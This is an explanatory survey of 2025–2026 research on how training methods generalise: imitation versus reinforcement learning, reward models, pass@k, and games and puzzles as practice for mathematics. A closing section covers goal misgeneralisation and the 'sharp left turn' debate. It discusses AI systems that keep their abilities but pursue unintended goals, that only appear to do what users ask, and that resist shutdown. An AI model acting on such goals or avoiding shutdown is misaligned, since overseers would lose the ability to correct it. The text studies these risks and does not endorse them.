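Imitation training usually uses far fewer examples than reinforcement learning. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning used about 1.15 million answers (140 updates, with 512 problems per update and 16 answers per problem). The imitation model trained on about 47,000 solutions, going through them one and a half times.

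Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether this explains the gap. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics by GRPO, with eight answers per problem, and compared it with imitation on increasingly similar amounts of data. They tested the models on twelve tasks outside mathematics:

| What imitation data matched | Solutions | Reasoning outside mathematics |
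|---|---|---|
| Problems, with one right answer each | about 15,000 | worse than reinforcement |
| Problems solved at least once during reinforcement | about 10,000 | better than with 15,000, but still worse |
| Right answers | about 39,000 | slightly worse than reinforcement |
| All answers, right or wrong | about 138,000 | about equal to reinforcement |

The last step is surprising because about 98,000 of the solutions the model imitated had wrong final answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these solutions still contained useful steps.

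The source of the solutions also mattered. When each problem had one solution, those written by the reinforcement-trained model worked better than those from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture with 30% from Qwen3-14B worked best. With 138,000 solutions, the best mixture had 10% from Qwen3-14B and 90% from the reinforcement-trained model, and it beat reinforcement itself. This shows that imitation can pass on what reinforcement found. Developers still might not have been able to skip reinforcement, since it had already trained the model that wrote most of the solutions.

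The benchmark scores in this study may partly reflect whether a model gives its answers in a form that can be scored. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the twelve tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, but 7.9 of those ten points came from three tests on which the base model did poorly. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement model 45.7%, and a model trained to imitate one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%. MMLU-Pro has at most ten options per question, so 1.1% is far below guessing, which suggests that the imitation model wasn't giving answers in a form that could be scored. More data may have helped imitation partly by correcting this.

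### Rare methods of solution

Hou and colleagues instead suggest that more data helps because it includes more of the unusual ways to solve a problem. They had another model label the methods in each solution, and it found 138, of which a few were very common and most were rare. A model trained to imitate one solution per problem gets many examples of the common methods but very few of some rare ones. Training on eight solutions per problem provides enough examples for the model to learn more of the rare methods. A method that is rare in mathematics may be the right one for a question in another subject.

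Models trained on more solutions used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and got more questions right with them. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the larger datasets could have improved the models in other ways. The researchers also counted a method as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times, so adding solutions was almost bound to raise coverage.

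They support the explanation with a mathematical model of a very small transformer, in which each problem has K correct methods. Reinforcement rewards all the methods equally, so the trained network uses each about 1/K of the time. A network trained by imitation uses each method as often as it appears in the data. When a new problem can be solved by only one method, the network trained by imitation succeeds if that method made up at least 1/log K of the solutions to the original problem, and gets no more than half right if it made up 1/K or less. For K = 100, these limits are about 22% and 1%.

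The proof assumes easier conditions for reinforcement learning than exist in practice. In the proof, training uses the reward for every method, including those the model would almost never try. A real GRPO run rewards only the answers it samples, so it too can miss a rare method. The small network also starts with the answer for each clue built in, so training only changes which clue it attends to.

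In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026), Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues trained the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B on problems whose solutions were all counterexamples to false statements. They made each false statement by removing a condition from a theorem. For example, no even number above 2 is prime, but without "above 2" the statement is false, because 2 is an even prime. A program checks whether a proposed counterexample works.

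After imitating 1,000 counterexamples, the model recognised none of 347 true theorems as true when asked in the style of its training, down from 27%. It had learned to produce a counterexample whether or not one existed. Reinforcement learning then raised the figure to 65%, although it too used only false statements. With a version of the reward that gave partial credit and penalised the model for saying there was no counterexample, the figure reached only 34%. The test contained only true theorems, so a model that had become readier to say "true" would also have scored higher. But this model wasn't calling everything true, because it still found counterexamples for half of the false statements in a separate test.

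### Mathematics and open-ended conversation

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check. Developers train chatbots on these requests with a *reward model*, a network trained on people's preferences to score whole answers. Comparisons between this training and training on checkable answers usually change both the questions and the reward, so they can't show which one matters.

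In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately. They trained Qwen3-4B with PPO on 5,000 prompts at a time. The last two columns show how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Hard mathematics (AIME) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
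|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though chat training didn't involve checking answers. Training on mathematics made the model much better at programming, although the mathematics set contained almost no programming. The prompts and the reward both made a large difference to conversation, however. Training on mathematics improved the model's conversation but left it far behind a model trained on chat. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in a model with 8 billion weights.

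The reward model's scores may favour correct reasoning to some extent, which would help explain the gains in mathematics. Alternatively, the base model may already have been able to do most of this mathematics and needed only a little training of almost any kind to do it reliably. In support of this, 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise the MATH500 score to 76.4%, while the conversation scores kept improving up to 5,000 prompts.

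The judge and the reward model might also share biases that people don't have. When a different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored AlpacaEval, the chat-trained model's preference rate dropped from 61.2% to 21.9% and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9% to 8.9%. The chat-trained model still scored higher, so only the size of its advantage depends on which of the two judges is used.

Developers can also train a model on mathematics with checked answers and then on chat. A model trained this way scored 83.2% on MATH500, better than either stage alone, and 80.3% on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval it scored only 48.8%, compared with 61.2% for training on chat alone.

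### New abilities or more frequent ones

If a little training on chat improves a model's mathematics, reinforcement learning may be drawing out abilities the base model already had. Yang Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2025, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew.

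A trained model can fall behind in this way if training narrows its range of approaches. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 5%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second, because it has stopped using the approach that worked. Its average pass@1 on the two problems rises from 17.5% to 45%, but its pass@100 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

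Critics replied that lucky guesses raise the base model's score when k is large. This can happen even in AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, since 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and found that reinforcement learning kept its advantage by this measure. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained for much longer on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles, and reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt.

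One way this could happen is that training makes the model more reliable at each step of a solution. Suppose a problem needs three steps, each of which the model gets right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem in 0.1% of attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 60%, it will solve the whole problem in 21.6% of attempts. No step is entirely new to the model, but it now needs about five attempts instead of about a thousand.

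Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved pass@k on 90 AIME problems for every k up to 32, whether the model had trained on mathematics or on chat. On MATH500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while badly formatted answers never exceeded 1.8%. This is good evidence that the model reasoned better on problems it could sometimes solve. It doesn't rebut Yue and colleagues' argument, because a base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would usually fail 32 times in a row.

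The counterexample experiment gives a less flattering picture of the gains. These are the results for the 201 false statements in its test:

| | Solved in one attempt | Solved within eight attempts | Answers the program could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 49% | 42% |
| After imitation | 35% | 64% | 82% |
| After reinforcement with partial credit | 50% | 68% | 94% |

Imitation produced most of the gain in pass@8 (success within eight attempts), while reinforcement mainly made the model succeed more often on its first try. The base model also scored low in large part because the program couldn't read many of its answers. Of the answers the program could read, 71% of the base model's were right, compared with 53% after reinforcement. This drop doesn't show that training made the model worse at finding counterexamples, because the base model may have given readable answers mainly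 to the easier questions. But pass@8 can rise because a model learns to write its answers in a form the program can read.

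## Games and puzzles as training for other tasks, 2025 and 2026

A program can score a game as easily as it can check a sum, and it can also generate new positions. From 2025, several teams trained language models on games or puzzles alone, then tested them on mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. DeepMind had trained AdA and its earlier XLand agents on games so that they could play other games. The newer tests involved much less similar tasks, since noughts and crosses has almost nothing in common with a competition algebra problem. If training on a game improves a model's algebra, the model can't have picked up the answers during that stage of training, though it had already read plenty of mathematics.

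### Self-play on three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a betting game with three cards. One model played both sides, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. At the end of each game, the winner got a reward of 1 and the loser got −1.

The player who moves first in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. To correct for this, the researchers keep a running average of the reward for each side of each game and subtract it from each new reward. If the first player averages 0.4, a win for that player counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

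The table gives average scores on eight tests, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, the researchers also trained models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by the larger model Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before | Imitation of games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
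| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Poker alone took the smallest model to 43.4, so the other two games added little.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to patterns of reasoning that games and mathematics share. A poker player might work out what happens after folding and after calling, much as a mathematician works through the cases of an equation. The researchers had GPT-4.1 look for such patterns in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. However, case-by-case analysis is a normal way to do mathematics, so its frequency in the solutions doesn't show that the model learned it from poker.

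The game results suggest a simpler explanation for some of the improvement, which is that the models may have learned to give usable answers. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its noughts-and-crosses games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player making random moves won 24.5%. The model probably often failed to give a legal move in the required form. It also won only 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, which was left out of training. After training on any one of the three games, it won at least 97.6% of its Pig Dice games, and so did the instruction-tuned version of the model, which had no game training. Learning to give usable answers could also have raised the reasoning scores. The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points on those tests, while the two models that developers had already trained to follow instructions or to reason gained 2.0 and 1.4.

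Training against a fixed opponent should also teach the answer format, but it improved reasoning less than self-play did, and training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse. This is some evidence that the quality of the games matters. But the fixed opponents may also have given the model less to learn from. After 16 steps against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model was winning no games, and a model that always loses gets the same reward whatever it tries. In self-play, it won about half its games throughout training.

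Some self-play systems train on tasks other than games. In Absolute Zero (2025), a model writes coding problems and solves them. In SPICE, from later that year, one copy of a model writes questions based on documents, and another copy answers them without seeing the documents.

### Constraint puzzles and competition mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT on four kinds of logic puzzle. In one of them, Bridges, the player connects islands so that each has the right number of bridges. The model could solve almost none of the puzzles at first, so reinforcement learning would have had little to reward. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate correct solutions from a stronger DeepSeek model. They then ran reinforcement learning twice from that point, using a close relative of GRPO, once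 with an ordinary reward and once with a bonus for unusual solutions.

| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before puzzles | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| After imitation | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| Then ordinary reinforcement | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| Or reinforcement with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

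On AIME, nearly all the improvement came from imitating DeepSeek's solutions. These covered only puzzles, but the model also learned a style of reasoning from them. The researchers trained a classifier to divide each answer into steps such as computing, checking, guessing and backtracking. On the hard mathematics problems, the average number of steps per answer rose from 2.8 to 19.6 after imitation. The model had already learned a good deal of mathematics in its earlier training, and it now used more steps to apply it.

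Ordinary reinforcement made the chains of computing and checking even longer. It also reduced tentative guesses from 2.0 to 0.6 per answer, and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that as the model got better at puzzles, its first approach usually worked, so trying alternatives wasted effort. A hard mathematics problem is more likely to need a second approach.

The bonus is meant to preserve these alternatives. For each correct solution, the researchers take the 100 tokens that the model would have found least likely just after imitation, and average −log p over them to get a novelty score s. The reward is then

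reward = ordinary reward + 0.1 · z, with z = (s − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover the correct solutions to the same puzzle, and z can't go beyond 2 in either direction. A wrong solution gets no bonus, so the model has nothing to gain from being merely strange. Backtracking returned to its earlier level, and guessing recovered to about 60% of its earlier level.

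It is less clear that this is why pass@32 rose from 29% to 36%. Both versions solved 20 of the 100 test problems, the version with the bonus solved another 16, and the ordinary version solved a different 9. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would happen about 23% of the time. On those 16 problems, the version with the bonus succeeded in only 24 of 512 attempts, or 4.7%. A model with that success rate would fail 32 times in a row on about a fifth of such problems. Only 3 of the 24 successful answers contained the sequences of guessing and backtracking that the researchers were looking for.

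The researchers also chose the checkpoint that scored best on mathematics from those trained with the bonus, which tends to exaggerate the result. The full rise from 16% to 36% is much less likely to be due to chance, but pass@1 rose only from 1.5% to 3.2%.

### A hundred games compared with mathematics and code

Neither study shows whether games are better practice than ordinary training problems. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *GlyphBench*, using Qwen3.5-4B. Their games include mazes, dungeon exploration and arcade games, drawn as grids of text characters with a key explaining each symbol. They trained one copy of the model on 100 games, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems, with similar reinforcement learning settings. They then tested all three on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically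 generated reasoning problems, with three attempts at each.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Programming | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The lead over the mathematics-trained model is 1.19 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 2.02. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of test problems but not in training, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind. The ranking also depends on the limit on answer length, which is about 32,000 tokens in the table. With a limit of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, the mathematics-trained model was ahead, and at 16,000 the difference was too small to tell which model was better. The mathematics-trained model also scored slightly higher, 74.74% to 74.19%, when a problem counted as solved if any of the three attempts succeeded, though this difference could be due to chance.

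The mathematics model may also have been at a disadvantage because its 100 problems were fixed, while each game could produce new situations. Its score on its training problems rose quickly and then levelled off, so it might have learned more from a larger set. Reasoning Gym contains games and grid puzzles, which are closer to the game training than to algebra. But the game-trained model also improved on the 23 kinds of problem that aren't games, from 48.5% to 58.1% with 8,000 tokens.

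Much of the gain could come from the model finishing more of its answers. Before training, 22.55% of its answers hit the 32,000-token limit, and after game training only 6.54% did. The average answer shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. If all the cut-off answers were wrong and just under half of the newly finished ones were right, that would account for the entire gain of 7.44 points. Training on mathematics and code also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so finishing more answers doesn't explain why one kind of training did better than another.

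Creus Castanyer and colleagues also compared the model before and after game training on harder tests of mathematics and software engineering, and found no clear improvement:

| Test | Before | After games | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena (competition mathematics) | 78.55% | 78.42% | −2.46 to +2.19 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 9.60% | 7.20% | −4.80 to 0.00 |
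| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 7.99% | 8.85% | −1.56 to +3.30 |

The mathematics test allowed answers of up to 65,500 tokens. A tendency to finish sooner should help less under such a high limit, which may partly explain why the gain disappeared. The intervals are too wide to rule out a small benefit or a small loss.

### A method that the model stopped using

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, looked at a case in which transfer fails even between puzzles of the same type. They showed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and asked for two inputs that would produce it. One such function takes the difference between each digit and the next, ignoring the sign, and compares the last digit with the first. It turns 5325 into 2130:

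5 − 3 = 2, 3 − 2 = 1, 5 − 2 = 3, 5 − 5 = 0

One way to work backwards from 2130 is to call the first digit a and count down. The second digit differs from the first by 2, so it can be a − 2. The third differs from the second by 1, so it can be a − 3. The final 0 means that the last digit equals the first, so it is also a, which gives the required difference of 3 from the third digit. Any a from 3 to 9 works, which gives 3103, 4214 and five more strings. Counting up instead gives another seven. A solver could also guess complete strings and check each one, but only 14 of the 10,000 four-digit strings are right.

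The researchers trained the model with GRPO on 18 functions, using outputs of four to six digits, and tested it on six others. On new problems of the familiar kind, it got about 90% right and derived the answer in 85% of its responses, according to a Gemini model whose classifications matched a person's on 96 of 100 responses. On harder problems that asked for three to six inputs instead of two, accuracy stayed above 80%. With outputs of six to ten digits, the model derived its answers less than half the time and tended to guess whole strings until it ran out of space. Accuracy dropped to 6% on the hardest functions, which also changed the length of the string, for example by combining the first and last digits into one.

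The model could use the better method, because it did so on easier problems. It seems to have chosen the worse one before analyzing the problem closely. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity at the very start of its reasoning to predict, better than chance, whether it would derive the answer or guess it.

Pang and Wang improved the model by training it on problems that were less like the test. Half of the new training problems used functions for which each output comes from only one input, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit, so the model never had to find several answers to them. On the hardest functions, the model returned almost completely to the better method of deriving its answers. On average across three training runs, the share of derived answers rose from 48.3% to 93.3%, and accuracy rose from 5.3% to 21.7%.

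Several checks make it likely that the single-answer problems themselves caused the effect. It appeared again with a different set of functions. Adding the same number of new functions with several possible answers didn't help, so variety alone isn't the explanation. Difficulty probably isn't either, because the single-answer problems weren't consistently harder for the model. But when they made up three-quarters of the training, the model derived even more of its answers and got fewer right, because it made more mistakes in carrying out the method and sometimes gave too few answers.

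### Information gained at each step

The researchers explain the effect by how much each step narrows the search. If there are N possible answers and M of them are right, finding a right one takes

D = log₂(N/M) bits

For the output 2130, D = log₂(10,000/14) ≈ 9.5 bits. Deducing that the first two digits differ by 2 reduces the candidates from 10,000 to 1,600, which gains log₂(10,000/1,600) ≈ 2.6 bits. Ruling out one wrong string gains only about 0.00014 bits. A model with limited space can therefore solve short problems with many answers by guessing, but not long ones. Guessing is also much less likely to earn a reward when a problem has a single answer, so training on such problems favours derivation.

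GRPO rewards only the final answer, so it may seem unable to favour one kind of step over another. Let p(t) be the model's chance of eventually succeeding after t tokens, and R the final reward, which is 1 or 0. Then

R − p(0) = Σ [p(t + 1) − p(t)]

because all the terms in between cancel. Averaged over many attempts, each token gets credit for how much it changes the chance of success. A useful step raises that chance in most of the answers that contain it, so training strengthens it even though no one marks it as useful.

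This shows how training can teach a method without scoring it, but the credit a step gets isn't proportional to the information it gains. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 1% gains 3.3 bits and gets a credit of 0.009, while one that raises it from 50% to 100% gains 1 bit and gets 0.5. The theory also doesn't explain why a model that has learned to derive answers to short problems goes back to guessing on long ones. Two further experiments support the theory. One gave the model less space to answer, and the other added conditions to the problems, such as a list of forbidden first digits. Both changes led to more derivation, but neither made the model as accurate overall as mixing in single-answer problems did.

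### Shared methods, orderly answers and formatting

The string experiment is the best evidence that the method a model learns affects how well it handles new problems. Training started from an instruction-tuned model, and the trained model got about 90% of the familiar problems right, so it had no trouble with the answer format. Changing the kind of training problem changed how often the model used the method, and accuracy on harder problems also rose. However, the training and test problems all involved strings of digits.

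The same experiment provides weaker evidence of transfer to mathematics. Across six mathematics tests, the average score was 35.1% for the original model, 35.9% after training on problems with several answers and 39.8% after the mixed training. Most of the gain from mixed training comes from three small tests, on which the model solved nine more problems out of 100.

Training on games might improve a model's mathematics by teaching it a method that works for both, or only by improving the format of its answers. Researchers could measure the effect of format by rewarding a model only for making legal moves and seeing how much its mathematics improves. The puzzle study needs a different control because its model learned both puzzle solutions and a long, careful style by imitating DeepSeek. Training another copy of the model on equally long DeepSeek answers about something unrelated to puzzles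 would show how much the style alone helps. For GlyphBench, researchers could compare the gains on problems the model already finished before training with the gains on those it didn't, since a better method should improve results on both.

All of these models have between 4 and 8 billion weights, and most belong to or derive from Alibaba's Qwen family. This matters because Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that some Qwen models got much better at mathematics even when trained with random rewards, while models from other families mostly didn't. Transfer from games isn't limited to Qwen, however, since the puzzle study used OLMo, and self-play raised the score of Octothinker, which derives from Llama, by 8 points. The failure on strings comes from a single Qwen model, which the researchers chose because the task was neither too hard nor too easy for it. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 27.1%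 on the familiar problems after training, and the newer Qwen3-4B reached 97.8% after 20 steps, too quickly for the researchers to study how it learned a method.

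## Whether goals carry over as abilities do, 2019 to 2026

The experiments on games and puzzles measured whether a model could solve new problems, but not what a capable system tries to do in a new situation when its training has left the goal open. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued, using humans as one example, that training can produce a system with a goal of its own, which only has to agree with the training objective on the training examples. In other situations, the system may competently pursue something its designers never wanted, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

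### The argument from human evolution

Natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors leave more descendants. It never selected anyone for rocket engineering, yet people have landed on the Moon. It also favoured a desire for sex, which used to lead to children, but people now use contraception. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), points out that our ancestors ate because they were hungry and could not have reasoned about reproductive success. People today can reason about it, but they haven't started eating in order to have more descendants. Human abilities carried over to the modern world much better than the link between human goals and reproduction did.

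Soares likewise expects that an AI system will at some point start to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering. He predicts that its *alignment*, the match between what it pursues and what its designers intend, will fail at the same time. He calls this the *sharp left turn*. Hubinger and colleagues had described a way training could go wrong, whereas Soares thinks it will go wrong by default. He imagines a company that uses video games to train a system to follow instructions, let certain characters remove it from the game and answer moral questions well. This training could work until the system became far more capable.

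The prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares doesn't count good answers to moral questions as much evidence against it. He also concedes that most of the warning signs he expects have already appeared, so people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

### Why a goal might carry over less well than an ability

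General ability lowers almost any loss, while a particular goal matters only where it leads to different behaviour from its rivals. Imagine a video game that pays a reward of 1 for collecting a coin, which nearly always lies at the end of the level. Let ε be the share of training levels in which it lies somewhere else, and let q be the share that contain a pit. If an agent that can't jump fails every level with a pit, and an agent that heads for the end misses every coin that lies elsewhere, then

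average reward lost by being unable to jump = q

average reward lost by heading for the end = ε

When 90% of levels have pits and 1% have the coin out of place, training rewards jumping in 90 times as many levels as it rewards the right goal over the wrong one. If the coin is never out of place (ε = 0), both goals earn the same reward, and which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias. Jumping is useful for both goals, so the agent learns it either way.

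Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but don't settle what goals that thinking serves. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that training can correct mistaken beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, while a goal that fits the training cases produces no such failures. For example, an engineer who miscalculates a load will see the bridge sag, but one who wants to build it in the wrong place will see no sign of a mistake. Soares also argues that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down, so greater ability would work against any training to accept shutdown.

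None of these reasons depends on human evolution, so they could hold even if the comparison with evolution fails. But they are weaker for goals that affect behaviour on nearly every task. If every training task rewards a model for doing what the user asked, training reinforces the goal of helping the user about as often as it does any ability. The remaining difficulty is that the model could instead learn a similar goal, such as appearing to do what the user asked, which leads to different behaviour only where the checking is poor.

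### Culture as the cause of the human jump

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, offers another explanation for the human leap in ability. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so little besides its genes passes to the next generation. Humans began to pass on some of what they learned through culture. Pope estimates how much difference this made by assuming that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

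2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.3 billion updates

Even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning reaches the next generation, culture accumulates the equivalent of about 100,000 updates in the time evolution takes to make one. These figures are guesses, but culture would still be much faster even if the estimate were too high by a factor of a thousand.

On this account, brains had always learned quickly, and culture kept what they learned from being lost. AI developers don't lose learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the resulting weights. Pope argues that to repeat what happened to humans, developers would have to build a learner whose objective didn't include human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than went into designing it, and let it run unsupervised.

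He also denies that contraception is an example of a trained goal failing in a new setting. Each person's brain learns from scratch, and a modern brain learns in a world that already contains contraceptives and ice cream. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore more like two models trained on different data than like one model trained in one setting and then moved to another.

Pope still thinks AI could improve very quickly, either by helping with AI research or by collecting its own training data. He expects alignment methods to keep working after most such improvements. For example, a method for training on human feedback should still work after developers adopt a better optimiser, though they may have to adjust some settings. The exceptions are methods that depend on a network's internal structure. He considers self-collected data riskier, because a model's values depend more on its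 data than on its design. He suggests testing whether alignment methods carry over by randomly choosing one method and one recent advance in ability, combining them, and checking whether the method still works.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz (2023) replies that AI systems that do AI research or create their own training data would be doing much the same thing human culture did. He also thinks the idea of separate training runs makes the future less predictable. If a mind's goals depend on the details of its training, and developers keep changing those details, earlier successes are less reassuring. Methods that kept working through small advances may also fail after a large one.

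His other objection is about evidence. If humans had progressed slowly over millions of years and had deliberately tried to maximise their descendants, people would surely have found this reassuring about AI. The opposite outcome must then be at least somewhat worrying. Pope replied in terms of probabilities. Let H be the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend to make such jumps. Then

odds of H after seeing the human jump = odds before × P(jump | H) / P(jump | not H)

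Suppose the odds start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and that the jump is certain if H is true:

| Chance of the human jump if H is false | Probability of H afterwards |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 100% | 20% |

Pope thinks culture would have caused the jump whether or not H were true, which puts him close to the bottom row. The jump is no evidence at all only if it was certain to happen, so Mowshowitz is right that "no evidence" is too strong. But if culture explains most of the jump, then the jump is weak evidence, and the case for a sharp left turn has to rest on other arguments.

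### The argument that values generalise further

Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), reverses the claim. A remark in a machine learning paper prompted the post: reward models, which score answers, usually generalise better than the models that write them. Millidge gives five reasons to think that judging outcomes is easier than achieving them:

- A reward model is often just a small addition to a language model, and developers put little effort into training it.
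- A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad. Uncertainty about how to achieve something has no such simple remedy.
- Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one.
- People's problems mostly come from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it. They seldom mistake a bad situation for a good one.
- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can bring it about.

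Human values are also a common subject of the text that models learn to predict, so models learn a good deal about them during pretraining.

This is a good argument that a capable model will understand what people want. But Soares predicts that systems will not pursue it, and a model could understand what people want without pursuing it. People who use contraception, for example, understand how it affects their number of descendants. Millidge acknowledges some of this gap, and admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in an agent that learns partly by trial and error. A model trained hard against a fixed reward model may also find bad answers that score well.

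### A designer in place of evolution

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, because the human genome is more like the code that sets up a training run and a lifetime of learning is more like the run itself. He replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. Ev can't write that goal into their minds directly, so she gives them drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sweet food. She tests her design in Africa, where it works well, and comes back in 2025.

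She finds people drinking Coca-Cola, exploring landscapes in video games, and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. They still have the drives she designed, but they have invented ways she never considered to satisfy or change them. People didn't care about their number of descendants as such, which hardly mattered in her tests but mattered much more once they could remake their surroundings.

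Byrnes thinks Pope explains only part of how people became able to do this. Progress requires generating and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them indefinitely. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available AI couldn't do all three to any significant degree, partly because what a model worked out in a conversation didn't change its weights, but he expected later systems to manage it. GPT-5.6 Sol's result in graph theory suggests that models can now go beyond known mathematics, but it doesn't show that they can keep building on what they find, or make similar progress where no proof can settle a question.

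The story of Ev supports the limited conclusion that a designer who chooses a creature's drives can still be surprised once it starts inventing new options. It can't show that the surprise will be unpleasant, because Ev is fictional and her deeper wishes could be anything. People disagree about the outcome even for real evolution. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have pointed out that humans still want children and haven't died out. Ev also left her creations alone for 100,000 years, while AI developers can supervise a system, examine its internal workings and correct it.

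Byrnes traces much of the dispute to different assumptions about supervision. If people check each new idea and option as it arises, they can say what they want, and Millidge's argument works well. If the system runs alone for a long time, its goals have to survive changes that nobody anticipated. Byrnes expects developers to move towards systems that run alone, and he leans pessimistic but doesn't think failure is certain.

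| | Main claim | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | Abilities will carry over much further than trained goals | Good behaviour now is strong evidence about far more capable systems |
| Pope | Culture caused the human jump | Human evolution is similar enough to AI training to be informative |
| Mowshowitz | The human case is still some evidence | A jump with a known cause can tell us nothing about AI |
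| Millidge | Judging outcomes is easier than achieving them | Values are harder to learn than abilities |
| Byrnes | Systems that invent new options will surprise their designers | Passing on knowledge is enough to explain human progress |

### The agent that ran past the coin

Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a clear case of goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, a Procgen game. They trained an agent on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin in the test levels. The agent still avoided obstacles and monsters skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It made this mistake much less often when the researchers randomised the coin's position in a few per cent of the training levels.

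This fits the calculation with ε. Heading for the end of the level had not reduced the agent's reward in training, and including a small number of levels in which it did was enough to change the goal. The remedy was easy because the researchers already knew which two goals the agent might confuse. Developers of a general-purpose system would first have to think of the rival goals, including some that lead to different behaviour only in situations nobody has yet imagined.

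The experiment shows that an ability can carry over when the intended goal doesn't. It can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose training levels where the two goals were impossible to tell apart. The test levels were also very similar to the training levels, so the agent's abilities didn't have to carry over very far.

### Goals left over from earlier training

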